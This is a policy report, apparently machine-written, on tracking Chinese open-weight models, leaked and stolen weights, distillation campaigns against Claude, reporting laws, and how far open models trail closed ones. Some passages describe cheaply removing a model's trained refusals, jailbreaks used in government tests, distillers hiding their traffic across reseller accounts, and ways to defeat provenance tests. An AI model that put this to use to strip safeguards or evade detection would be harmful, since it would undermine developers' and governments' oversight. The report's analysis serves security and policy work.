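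They published a 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November. All three companies supplied documents and briefed the staff. The House Homeland Security Committee also lists as sources written answers, the companies' internal evaluation records, classified briefings, consultations with AI developers and security executives, and closed meetings with agencies and academics. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the inquiry looked at where the models came from, how their makers trained them and how companies acquire them. In July, the House Homeland Security Committee explained in *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) that the purpose was to assess risks to national security, cybersecurity and the economy. Biological misuse was therefore not the inquiry's main concern.

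The committees' first finding was that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is hard to see because nobody needs a contract with the developer to download a model. Airbnb, for example, runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). By the company's figures, one helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between Airbnb and its guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Use on this scale could in principle come from a single download of each model.

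Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, so an official who looked for payments to Alibaba would find none. The companies do pay for the computers, but a bill for rented computers does not have to identify the model running on them.

DoorDash used a wider range, according to IANS. Its engineers had tried or downloaded models from six or more Chinese developers. The company had 25 families of Chinese models in approved use, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. That cut-off is sensible for a large company but would be far too high for tracking misuse, because $5,000 pays for 78 hours of running Kimi K3 on rented chips at Hyperstack's figure of $64 an hour. DoorDash also estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could drop most of the others almost at once.

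The remaining four findings are mostly about economic competition and security. The committees found that companies choose Chinese models for their price, flexibility and performance, and that America lacks a competitive alternative. They accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models, described open release as a strategy to make other countries dependent, and warned that the risks are growing as the models improve. The two Republican chairmen, who wrote the foreword, clearly favour American models, but the companies' own figures do not depend on that view. Yeni Safak noted that the committees did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive data.

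Three companies cannot represent American business as a whole, and the committees called them "illustrative, not exhaustive". An inquiry like this also cannot reach individuals. It can, however, reveal use that the other methods miss. The committees found a Chinese military project, described in a public procurement document, that called for models from four Chinese developers to run on a network with no internet connection. Scans and traffic counts would not find that system.

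### The proposed AI bill of materials

The committees made 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that they include a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product. A buyer could use this list to check whether a chatbot or a coding tool contained a particular model, even if the seller had renamed it. Congress has not enacted any of this. Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* described a separate administration plan to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

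Such lists would help most if testers found that a popular model gave dangerous biological advice or that somebody had tampered with it. A government could then quickly work out which hospitals, laboratories and software suppliers relied on the model. At present it would have to ask them one at a time, and some would not know. A supplier can list only what its own suppliers have told it, so one missing or false entry makes every list further along the chain wrong. The lists would also miss models that people alter at home, because they would cover only products that are bought or sold.

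### Tracing a model to its parent

Tracking has to cover derivatives as well as the original files, because a model usually keeps its abilities when someone renames it, compresses it or trains it further. The easiest way to identify a derivative is to read what its uploader declared. Hugging Face lets uploaders label the parent model, and Lambert and Brand used these labels to build their family trees. They counted only derivatives with more than five downloads and left out models that people had merely converted to run on home computers. Qwen was the parent of 69% of the new derivatives in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024.

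The label is voluntary, and Longpre and colleagues found that Hugging Face's records often lacked information about which model another was derived from, so they paid trained annotators to research the most downloaded models by hand. Lambert and Brand also found that spam had distorted their June 2024 figures despite the filter. The label works well for following honest developers as a group, but it can't be used to find someone who leaves it blank.

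A file hash is a short code that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. Identical files always have the same hash, so hashes work well for finding exact copies, such as a leaked model uploaded under a new name. But if a single weight changes, the hash changes completely. Converting a model from 16 bits per weight to 4 changes nearly every weight, although the model behaves much as before.

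Configuration files can reveal more about a model's origin. They specify how the parts of a model fit together, and developers often leave them unchanged when they build on another model. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest model, with some government funding, and that people who inspected its configuration files found it was built on DeepSeek V3. Matching files are strong evidence that one model came from another, but the two developers may only have used the same design, and anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can edit the files.

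A model's origin is harder to hide from statistical comparison. If examiners have both models' weights, they can compare them directly, because further training usually changes the weights only slightly. Two models trained separately will have weights that look unrelated, even if the models share the same design. If the suspect model is available only through a website or an app, examiners have to compare answers instead. They ask both models the same questions and count how often the answers match, then do the same with models unrelated to either. For example, using invented numbers, if unrelated models' answers match the suspect's about 45% of the time and a candidate's match 70% of the time, the candidate is probably related to the suspect.

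*Witness Overlap* (2026) tested a method of this kind, published by Nikolic and colleagues in 2025, on 176 language models. The method found 146 of the 160 true pairs of parent and derivative, a miss rate of just under 9%. It wrongly matched one of 2,400 pairs of unrelated models, a false-alarm rate of about 0.04%.

These results are good for checking a single suspect model but less reassuring for searching a whole library. If 100 undeclared derivatives of one capable model were hidden among 100,000 uploads, the test would find 91 of them at these rates. It would also flag about 42 unrelated models, so nearly a third of its flags would be wrong. The true number of false flags could be much lower or higher, since the researchers saw only one false match in total. Somebody would have to check each flag by other means before a government acted on it.

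*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a test meant to set a limit on false matches in advance. The test returns a set of likely relatives instead of a single verdict, which suits models built from more than one source. In one trial with two true relatives among 50 candidates, the set contained both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models, so it rarely included a wrong one.

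All this assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the test, as *Stemma* (2026) states openly. Its method works on a suspect model that gives only text answers. It allows for ordinary further training, but not for an owner who has adapted the model or service to recognise the test questions and change its answers. The examiner also needs the score that the suspected parent model gives every possible next fragment of text. Anyone can get these scores from an open-weight model, but if the parent is a closed model that thieves may have copied, only the developer is likely to have them.

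Even a certain match shows only where a model came from. A derivative of a model that did well on biology tests probably keeps most of that ability, so testers can start with those derivatives. But a derivative's maker may have added biological data, so it could outperform its parent.

### The case of Composer 2

Anysphere built its coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, and offered it in Cursor as its flagship model under its own name. According to the House committees, the public learned of the Moonshot base only after an independent developer identified it.

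Most of the methods above would have failed here. Anysphere's download of Kimi K2.5 was one among many, and download logs don't show what a company does with a model afterwards. Composer 2 was proprietary, so outsiders couldn't compare its weights or hash its files, and Anysphere's changes would have changed the hash anyway. A library label didn't help either, because Anysphere sold the model through its own product. Outsiders could only examine how the service behaved and any technical traces it exposed.

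Anysphere's own technical report, which the House committees could cite, confirmed the developer's identification of the Moonshot base. The company, which SpaceX had bought by then, later told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", as Mint reported. This was about the easiest case possible, because the product was well known and had many technically skilled users, and the company had a reputation to protect and no reason to deny the truth for long. Someone who ran an altered model in private would have no such users and would not confirm where the model came from.

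The best argument for an AI bill of materials is probably that it would have listed Kimi K2.5 from the start, so Anysphere's customers would not have had to rely on a curious stranger to learn what they were using.

### Counting models without safeguards

The most concerning derivatives for biological misuse are those whose makers have removed the parent model's trained refusals. Casper and colleagues put the number of such text models in the thousands, consistent with CBS News' count of more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face.

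Both figures are rough, and the CBS News search could find only models whose makers advertise the change. The total would probably fall a good deal if analysts applied Lambert and Brand's rules, which leave out converted copies and models with five downloads or fewer. It would rise again, by an unknown amount, if they could also test unlabelled models. The number of entries is also a poor measure of use, since a handful of them may account for most of the downloads.

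For a risk assessment, the total number of altered versions matters less than which models they were made from and how soon after release they appear. One altered version of the strongest open model gives that model's abilities to everyone who finds it, while a thousand altered versions of a weak model add little danger. Monitors could record both the original model and the timing from public pages. They should assume an altered version exists even when none is listed, because making one costs little and someone who makes one for private use has no reason to upload it. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees cited an estimate of $4,400 for cutting one leading Chinese model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

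### Who holds the records

Hugging Face has the best download data, and outsiders depend on its cooperation to get it. Lambert and Brand needed the company's help to cover the years before they started their own daily count. Longpre and colleagues, whose team included several Hugging Face employees, published the weekly download history, but their public dashboard uses the less precise public counts. OpenRouter decides which traffic data it publishes, and each cloud company has data only on its own customers.

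The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed a $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, which holds the most important of these records, and had promised to leave the platform open. Nvidia sells the chips that most people use to run models, releases its own models and, as Rogin and Frankel reported, organised the July letter against early restrictions on open weights. It would gain from the wider spread of open models. That does not mean it will withhold or distort the figures, but a government that relies on them would be wise to agree on access in advance and maintain an independent count like Lambert and Brand's.

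Governments might also want to know who downloads a model, which raises a serious privacy objection. Hugging Face can evidently distinguish between users in its logs, because Longpre and colleagues were able to count at most one download per user per day. Nearly everyone in those logs is a student, researcher, hobbyist or company with a lawful purpose. A list of their names would expose what they are working on, and thieves or a less scrupulous government could misuse it. For a model as popular as gpt-oss-120b, investigators would have very little chance of identifying a dangerous person from the list alone.

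Requiring people to identify themselves before downloading a model could also make the data less accurate. Anyone who dislikes having their name on file, even with nothing to hide, can get the same weights from a mirror site or a friend, and the official count would miss those copies. To plan defences, officials need to know how many copies of a capable model people are downloading, how fast and roughly where. Weekly totals by country would provide this without names. Police who already suspect someone have a stronger case for seeing that person's records, and they can make it to a judge.

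## Leaks, thefts and distillation

Download logs and library pages cover models that someone chose to publish. Evidence about leaks, thefts and distillation is patchier because companies keep most of it private.

### Two leaks that became public

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights, and gave the files to researchers who applied. A week later somebody leaked the weights, and the leak came to light because that person posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another.

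By 10 March, two weeks after LLaMA's controlled release, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published llama.cpp, a program that ran the smaller versions of the model on a laptop. Nobody knows how many people obtained the files, since BitTorrent keeps no central count. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the weights or tools for fetching them. In June the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the company had assessed the risk. In July Meta released the stronger Llama 2 for almost anyone to download, so the leak soon mattered much less.

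On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's closed models. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an older model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. Mistral did not insist that the model be taken down, and Mensch suggested on its page that the uploader might credit the company. Users soon converted the compressed files into a form they could train further and published derivatives.

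In both cases the weights seem to have leaked through people with legitimate access, not through a break-in to the developer's network. Every research partner or customer with a copy is another possible source of a leak, however good the developer's own security is. Neither leak matters much for biological risk now, because anyone can download far stronger models.

The public record for 2025 and 2026 appears to contain no confirmed theft or leak of a leading closed model's weights, but other material has leaked. In March 2026, a wrong setting in Anthropic's publishing system exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including draft announcements of the unreleased model Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Fortune broke the story, and Anthropic confirmed that the model existed. No weights leaked, but anyone tracking the lag between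 open and closed models learned early that a much stronger closed model was coming.

### Who could steal weights, and what would stop them

A spy agency that stole a model would have good reasons to keep the theft secret. Publishing the weights would give them to its rivals and prompt the developer to fix whatever weakness the agency had used.

The usual guide to this problem is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They identified 38 ways of attacking a developer, estimated which kinds of attacker could use each, and defined five security levels. A developer at a given level should be able to stop the corresponding kind of attacker and all weaker ones.

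| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state cyber agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
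| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Officials can use the levels to judge which attackers might already have a model. If a developer has reached SL3, a criminal gang probably does not have its weights, but a government that badly wanted them might. Protection at SL5 is still under development. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, only in May 2026. Developers' security practices may also lag behind their plans. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops.

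A theft becomes public only if the developer notices it and someone discloses it. Suppose developers notice half of all thefts by states, and one in five of the thefts they notice becomes public. Each theft then has a 10% chance of becoming known. If five thefts had taken place, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the public knew of none of them. These rates are invented, but any realistic rates would make the count of known thefts a lower bound. An empty public record for 2025 and 2026 is therefore weak evidence that no state has stolen a model.

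Companies do sometimes keep breaches secret. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, partly because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but the FBI could not check because OpenAI had not told it about the breach.

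That hacker took ideas, which are even harder to track than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to research methods and finds 44 ways to attack them. A rival can pick up some insights from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. These insights could help another laboratory build a comparable model sooner, and officials would probably mistake the result for independent progress.

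### What Anthropic saw in its accounts

Distillation gives the developer more chance to notice, because the other company has to query the developer's model repeatedly. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the companies had used resellers that spread requests across networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

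The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, a number a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic said the pattern revealed the campaigns, because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of similar requests, all targeting the same narrow skill.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | What Anthropic said linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request data traced to particular researchers |
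| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request data matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted its published product plans |

The MiniMax case is the most useful for monitoring because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its launch. A government that heard about such a campaign before the model's release would know roughly which abilities to expect and could have its tests ready.

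If Anthropic's description is accurate, it has good evidence of who was asking the questions. But it did not publish the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot check that description. It also competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China, which it argued the findings justified. TechInformed reported that none of the three had publicly answered the accusations when its article appeared.

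The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a new model learned. The campaigns targeted reasoning, coding and software tool use, and Anthropic reported no attempt to extract biological knowledge. General reasoning could still make a model more helpful with biology. Anthropic warned that copied models were unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people using Claude to develop biological weapons. That is plausible, but testers can check it once the new model is available, without knowing how its developer trained it.

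Anthropic's later figures are much larger. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, it accused Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. By September it was accusing seven Chinese laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Anthropic put Alibaba's total from May to July at more than 151 million and Moonshot's at more than 23 million. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges took place in just 14 days, at about 860,000 a day, which is more than three times Moonshot's average.

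These figures cannot be added together because the two periods for Alibaba overlap. Better detection may explain part of the increase since February. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. This is the company's own early estimate, and it excludes any campaigns Anthropic has not detected.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

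Moonshot AI faced accusations of distillation almost as soon as it unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, when a screenshot circulated in which the model called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it did so in a significant share of them. This suggests that the training data included Claude's answers, but Moonshot could have collected them from public web pages. The finding also does not show which version of Claude the answers came from or how much they improved K3.

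Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, denied the rumours on 21 July. 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術* reported that he attributed the model's performance to three techniques the company had developed itself, including a training method that he said got twice the value from the same data.

The next day Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's newest model at the time. He also claimed that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection, and that it had acquired restricted Nvidia servers (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Anthropic's account records alone would probably not reveal an internal platform or a purchase of servers, so the government may have had its own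 intelligence. But Kratsios published no evidence. When the House Committee on Homeland Security repeated the claim about the platform that month, it wrote only that Moonshot "may have" operated one.

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "entirely unfounded", according to Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*. Several American researchers also doubted the explanation. Dir.bg's *Разследване* quoted Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, who said Fable had been public only since 1 July, leaving about two weeks to collect the data, train a model and launch it. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the download study discussed earlier, said distillation alone was no longer enough to build a top model.

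These objections are convincing against the claim that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable. Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked the release of K3 as harmful to the industry, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance, according to a Chinese report of Moonshot's denial. But the objections do not rule out that Moonshot used some of Fable's answers late in training, or learned from earlier versions of Claude over many months. Moonshot most likely did a great deal of original work and also used some of Claude's answers, but nobody outside the company can say how much those answers helped.

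On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made a broader claim in a joint advisory, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies believed the Chinese government probably knew. CyberScoop quoted them as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes, which noted that the published figures do not measure how much Chinese AI owes to distillation. The three agencies' agreement is some evidence that the campaigns took place, but their claim that distillation is the core of the strategy is harder to accept without such a measure.

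If Chinese open models depend mainly on distillation, better account controls should lengthen the lag between closed and open models. But a government that counted on those extra months would be caught unprepared if the Chinese developers were doing most of the work themselves.

### What a government learns only from companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing warning signs of distillation in the spring of 2026 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Sharing them helps because each company sees only the requests sent to its own models, and a reseller banned by one company can move to another. Anthropic said that partners who had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms helped it identify some of the February campaigns.

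The arrangement is voluntary and was set up for companies to warn one another. Anthropic believes competition law makes such exchanges harder than they need to be, and has asked Congress to make them easier. A House bill and a draft committee report both encouraged a government-supported sharing centre, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Anthropic's threat report for September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes passing intelligence to authorities "where appropriate", so the company decides what to tell officials.

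An intelligence agency may learn of a theft by watching the thieves. Otherwise, to judge what the new holder can do, officials depend on the developer to tell them that weights were stolen, which model they belong to, whether the thieves took a complete copy, and whether that version had been trained to refuse dangerous requests. A version without this training would be especially worrying, because the new holder would not need to remove its refusals.

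### Duties to report lost weights

The EU, California and New York now have rules that deal with the loss of model weights. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds deadlines. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

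| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights out of the company | Five days after the developer becomes aware | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Binds only companies that sign |
| California SB 53 | Unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, that results in death or injury | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services | Leaves out a theft that has hurt nobody |
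| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's after amendment | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Probably the same as California's |

What triggers a reporting duty matters more than the deadline. Suppose a foreign spy agency copies a leading model's weights on 1 March and the developer notices on 1 May. If the developer has signed the EU Code, it must tell the AI Office by 6 May. It would not have to report the theft to California unless the theft had led to a death or injury, and investigators might need years to connect an attack with a stolen model. New York's 72-hour deadline would be of little use for the same reason. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further, covering theft or accidental release that clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

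Size thresholds leave another gap. The EU presumes that a model belongs in its strictest category if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, while California and New York set the line at 10²⁶. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of weights times the number of text fragments in the training data. For the largest LLaMA model, which Meta trained on 1.4 trillion fragments, this gives:

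**6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²³**

That is about 1/18 of the EU's threshold and 1/180 of the American one, so a similar leak today would normally trigger none of these duties. Exempting a weak language model is reasonable, but the same thresholds would also exempt a small model that was unusually good at biology.

Distillation probably also falls outside all three sets of rules, since no weights leave the developer. Anthropic chose to publish its February findings and write to the senators, but another company could have kept the same facts to itself.

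The reports also go to different offices, and none go to CAISI, the federal body that tests models. The EU's AI Office could learn that a foreign government holds a leading American model while the American officials responsible for assessing the model's biological abilities still assume that only the developer has it. Congress could fix much of this by requiring developers to tell CAISI about any serious loss of weights within days, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Developers can only report losses they notice, so the government would also need some assurance that they can detect them.

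## How far open models trail closed ones, and what tests show

Officials can learn what people could do with a model only by testing it, since even a complete record of who holds which model would not show this. By running the same tests on open and closed models, they can also measure how long an ability found in the best closed models takes to appear in models anyone can download. NTIA called this interval the policymaking runway.

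### How to compute the lag

The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) and an open-weight model first reaching it. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) measured the lag using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard benchmarks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, scored 51. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier.

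Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60, and nobody could yet say how long open models would take to reach that score. Analysts can compute a lag only for a level that open models have already reached. Using that lag to predict when open models will reach the next level assumes that they will keep catching up at the same pace.

Other testers gave GLM-5.2 different tasks and got different results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combined 15 benchmarks in mathematics, science, software and cybersecurity, and also scored cybersecurity separately. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short cybersecurity tasks and a few simulated computer networks that the model had to break into step by step.

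| Test | Closed model with similar results | Its release | GLM-5.2's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Almost 7 months |

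GLM-5.2 trails closed models by 3.4 to almost 7 months, depending on the test. It had nearly caught up on short tasks but did worse at carrying out a long plan. UK AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few networks to test on.

The measured gap also depends on whether developers could have seen the test. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI scored Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at 75 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81. On PortBench, CAISI's own private programming test, the scores were 42 and 78. The two tests cover somewhat different skills, which may explain part of the wider gap. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

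CAISI combines its benchmarks with a method that researchers first developed for human exams. Each model gets an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model answers the question correctly is:

**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. CAISI plots ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points stronger would have odds of 10 to 1 on the same question, or about 91%. The method works well even when some results are missing, but it gives each model a single ability score across all subjects, so a model that was excellent at coding and poor at biology would score somewhere in between. CAISI avoids this problem for cybersecurity by fitting a separate scale, and it could do the same for biology.

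### Three months, four months or six

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the gap using the Epoch Capabilities Index, another combined score. In October 2025 it found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026 it found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

For each day in the period, Epoch takes the best open model available and works out how long ago the best closed models reached that level, then averages these lags. This matters because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so Epoch doesn't measure it only when a model comes out. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. On those scores, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on its first day, and would have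 been at least six months behind by 20 May if no better open model had appeared.

The scores are uncertain, however. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, the open model, is 148.4 to 159.3, and its range for Gemini 3 Pro is 150.8 to 161.4, so Kimi K2.6 might be better. To account for this, Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts the open model as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations.

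That rule is lenient. If Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher best estimate, the average lag since January 2026 would be six months. The government in the earlier example, which needs one month for testing and six to act, would then need one month of warning instead of three. Officials who want to know when an open model *might* match a dangerous closed one should use the four-month figure because it is more cautious.

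Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger than its estimate. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, and Epoch can score only models with enough public results. If a company withholds a much stronger model but lets officials test it, they have more time to prepare than the estimate implies.

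The increase in the lag from three months to four is poor evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the later period covers only five months. The index may also have shifted. In October 2025 Epoch described the average gap of about 7 points as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in its May 2026 table those two models are less than 3 points apart.

Older estimates varied even more. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch estimate that open models trailed by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the lag at 4 to 8 months, using other organisations' data. Models small enough for home use take longer to catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best available performance within a year. Governments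 therefore have somewhat longer to prepare for use on home computers, which leaves no trace at a cloud company, than for the first open release.

### The cyber figure and its limits

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity, less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI's short tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually require more than ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each. Its main simulated network required 32 steps, which UK AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

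The institute also tested DeepSeek V4-Pro. It matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on the short tasks. But on the main network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been among the best closed models at cybersecurity. So two open models that perform similarly on short tasks can perform quite differently on long ones.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by 6 to 7 months in cyber ability, with a newer model, GLM-5.3, leading the open models. This could mean the lag had grown since July, but Epoch used different tests, and its range overlaps with the July one. UK AISI had warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps in cyber ability it saw in April 2026 in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

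UK AISI's other warning matters more for biosecurity. It tested only cybersecurity and wrote that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from the results. In biology, open models could trail by more or less than 4 to 7 months. A computer can check within seconds whether an attempt to break into a test network has worked, so a developer can train a model on huge numbers of automatically marked attempts. Open models could be slower to catch up in biology because many practical questions can be settled only by an experiment, which might take weeks. But they could also be faster, because much of what biology tests ask about is in textbooks and papers that any developer can use. Some developers also remove biological material from their training data, while others don't.

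### What testers have found in biology

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how far open models trail closed ones on biological tasks alone. The closest is an evaluation of GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, a Paris research organisation. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, SaferAI found that the model was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and that it refused none of them. This fits the general estimates, but it is a rough figure for both fields combined, and a biological warning scheme would need a specific number of months for biology.

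In the RAND interview mentioned earlier, Steph Guerra said her team at RAND evaluated a few open-weight models on biology and found their capabilities "quite comparable to those of frontier models". She did not name the models or give scores. Her finding is compatible with a lag of several months, because if the best closed models are already near the top of a test, a model four months behind will be near the top too.

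CAISI's science results show this happening. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. FrontierScience covers the same subjects, and CAISI used its short-answer questions from science olympiads. The scores below are percentages, with margins of about two or three points either way.

| Model | Weights | GPQA Diamond | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|
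| GLM-5.2 | Open | 91.4 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 90.4 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 90.9 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 95.5 | 79.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 92.9 | 83.0 |

GPQA Diamond is too easy to separate GLM-5.2 from Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher, so this test alone would show no lag. Neither score is specific to biology, and olympiad questions have little to do with making a weapon.

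CAISI's one test on sensitive biological questions measured how willing the models were to answer. Software graded whether each model complied with the request and how much relevant detail it gave. GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but it complied much more often than the American models and gave more detail than the American models did. CAISI also tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around a refusal, but these often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

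CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct. A model that gave long, confident and false instructions would score as less safe on this test than one that gave short, correct ones, although the second would be more dangerous. The results are useful for comparing safeguards, but officials can't use them to judge whether GLM-5.2 is capable enough in biology to be a concern. SaferAI saw no refusals, and its results probably differ from CAISI's because the two used different tasks.

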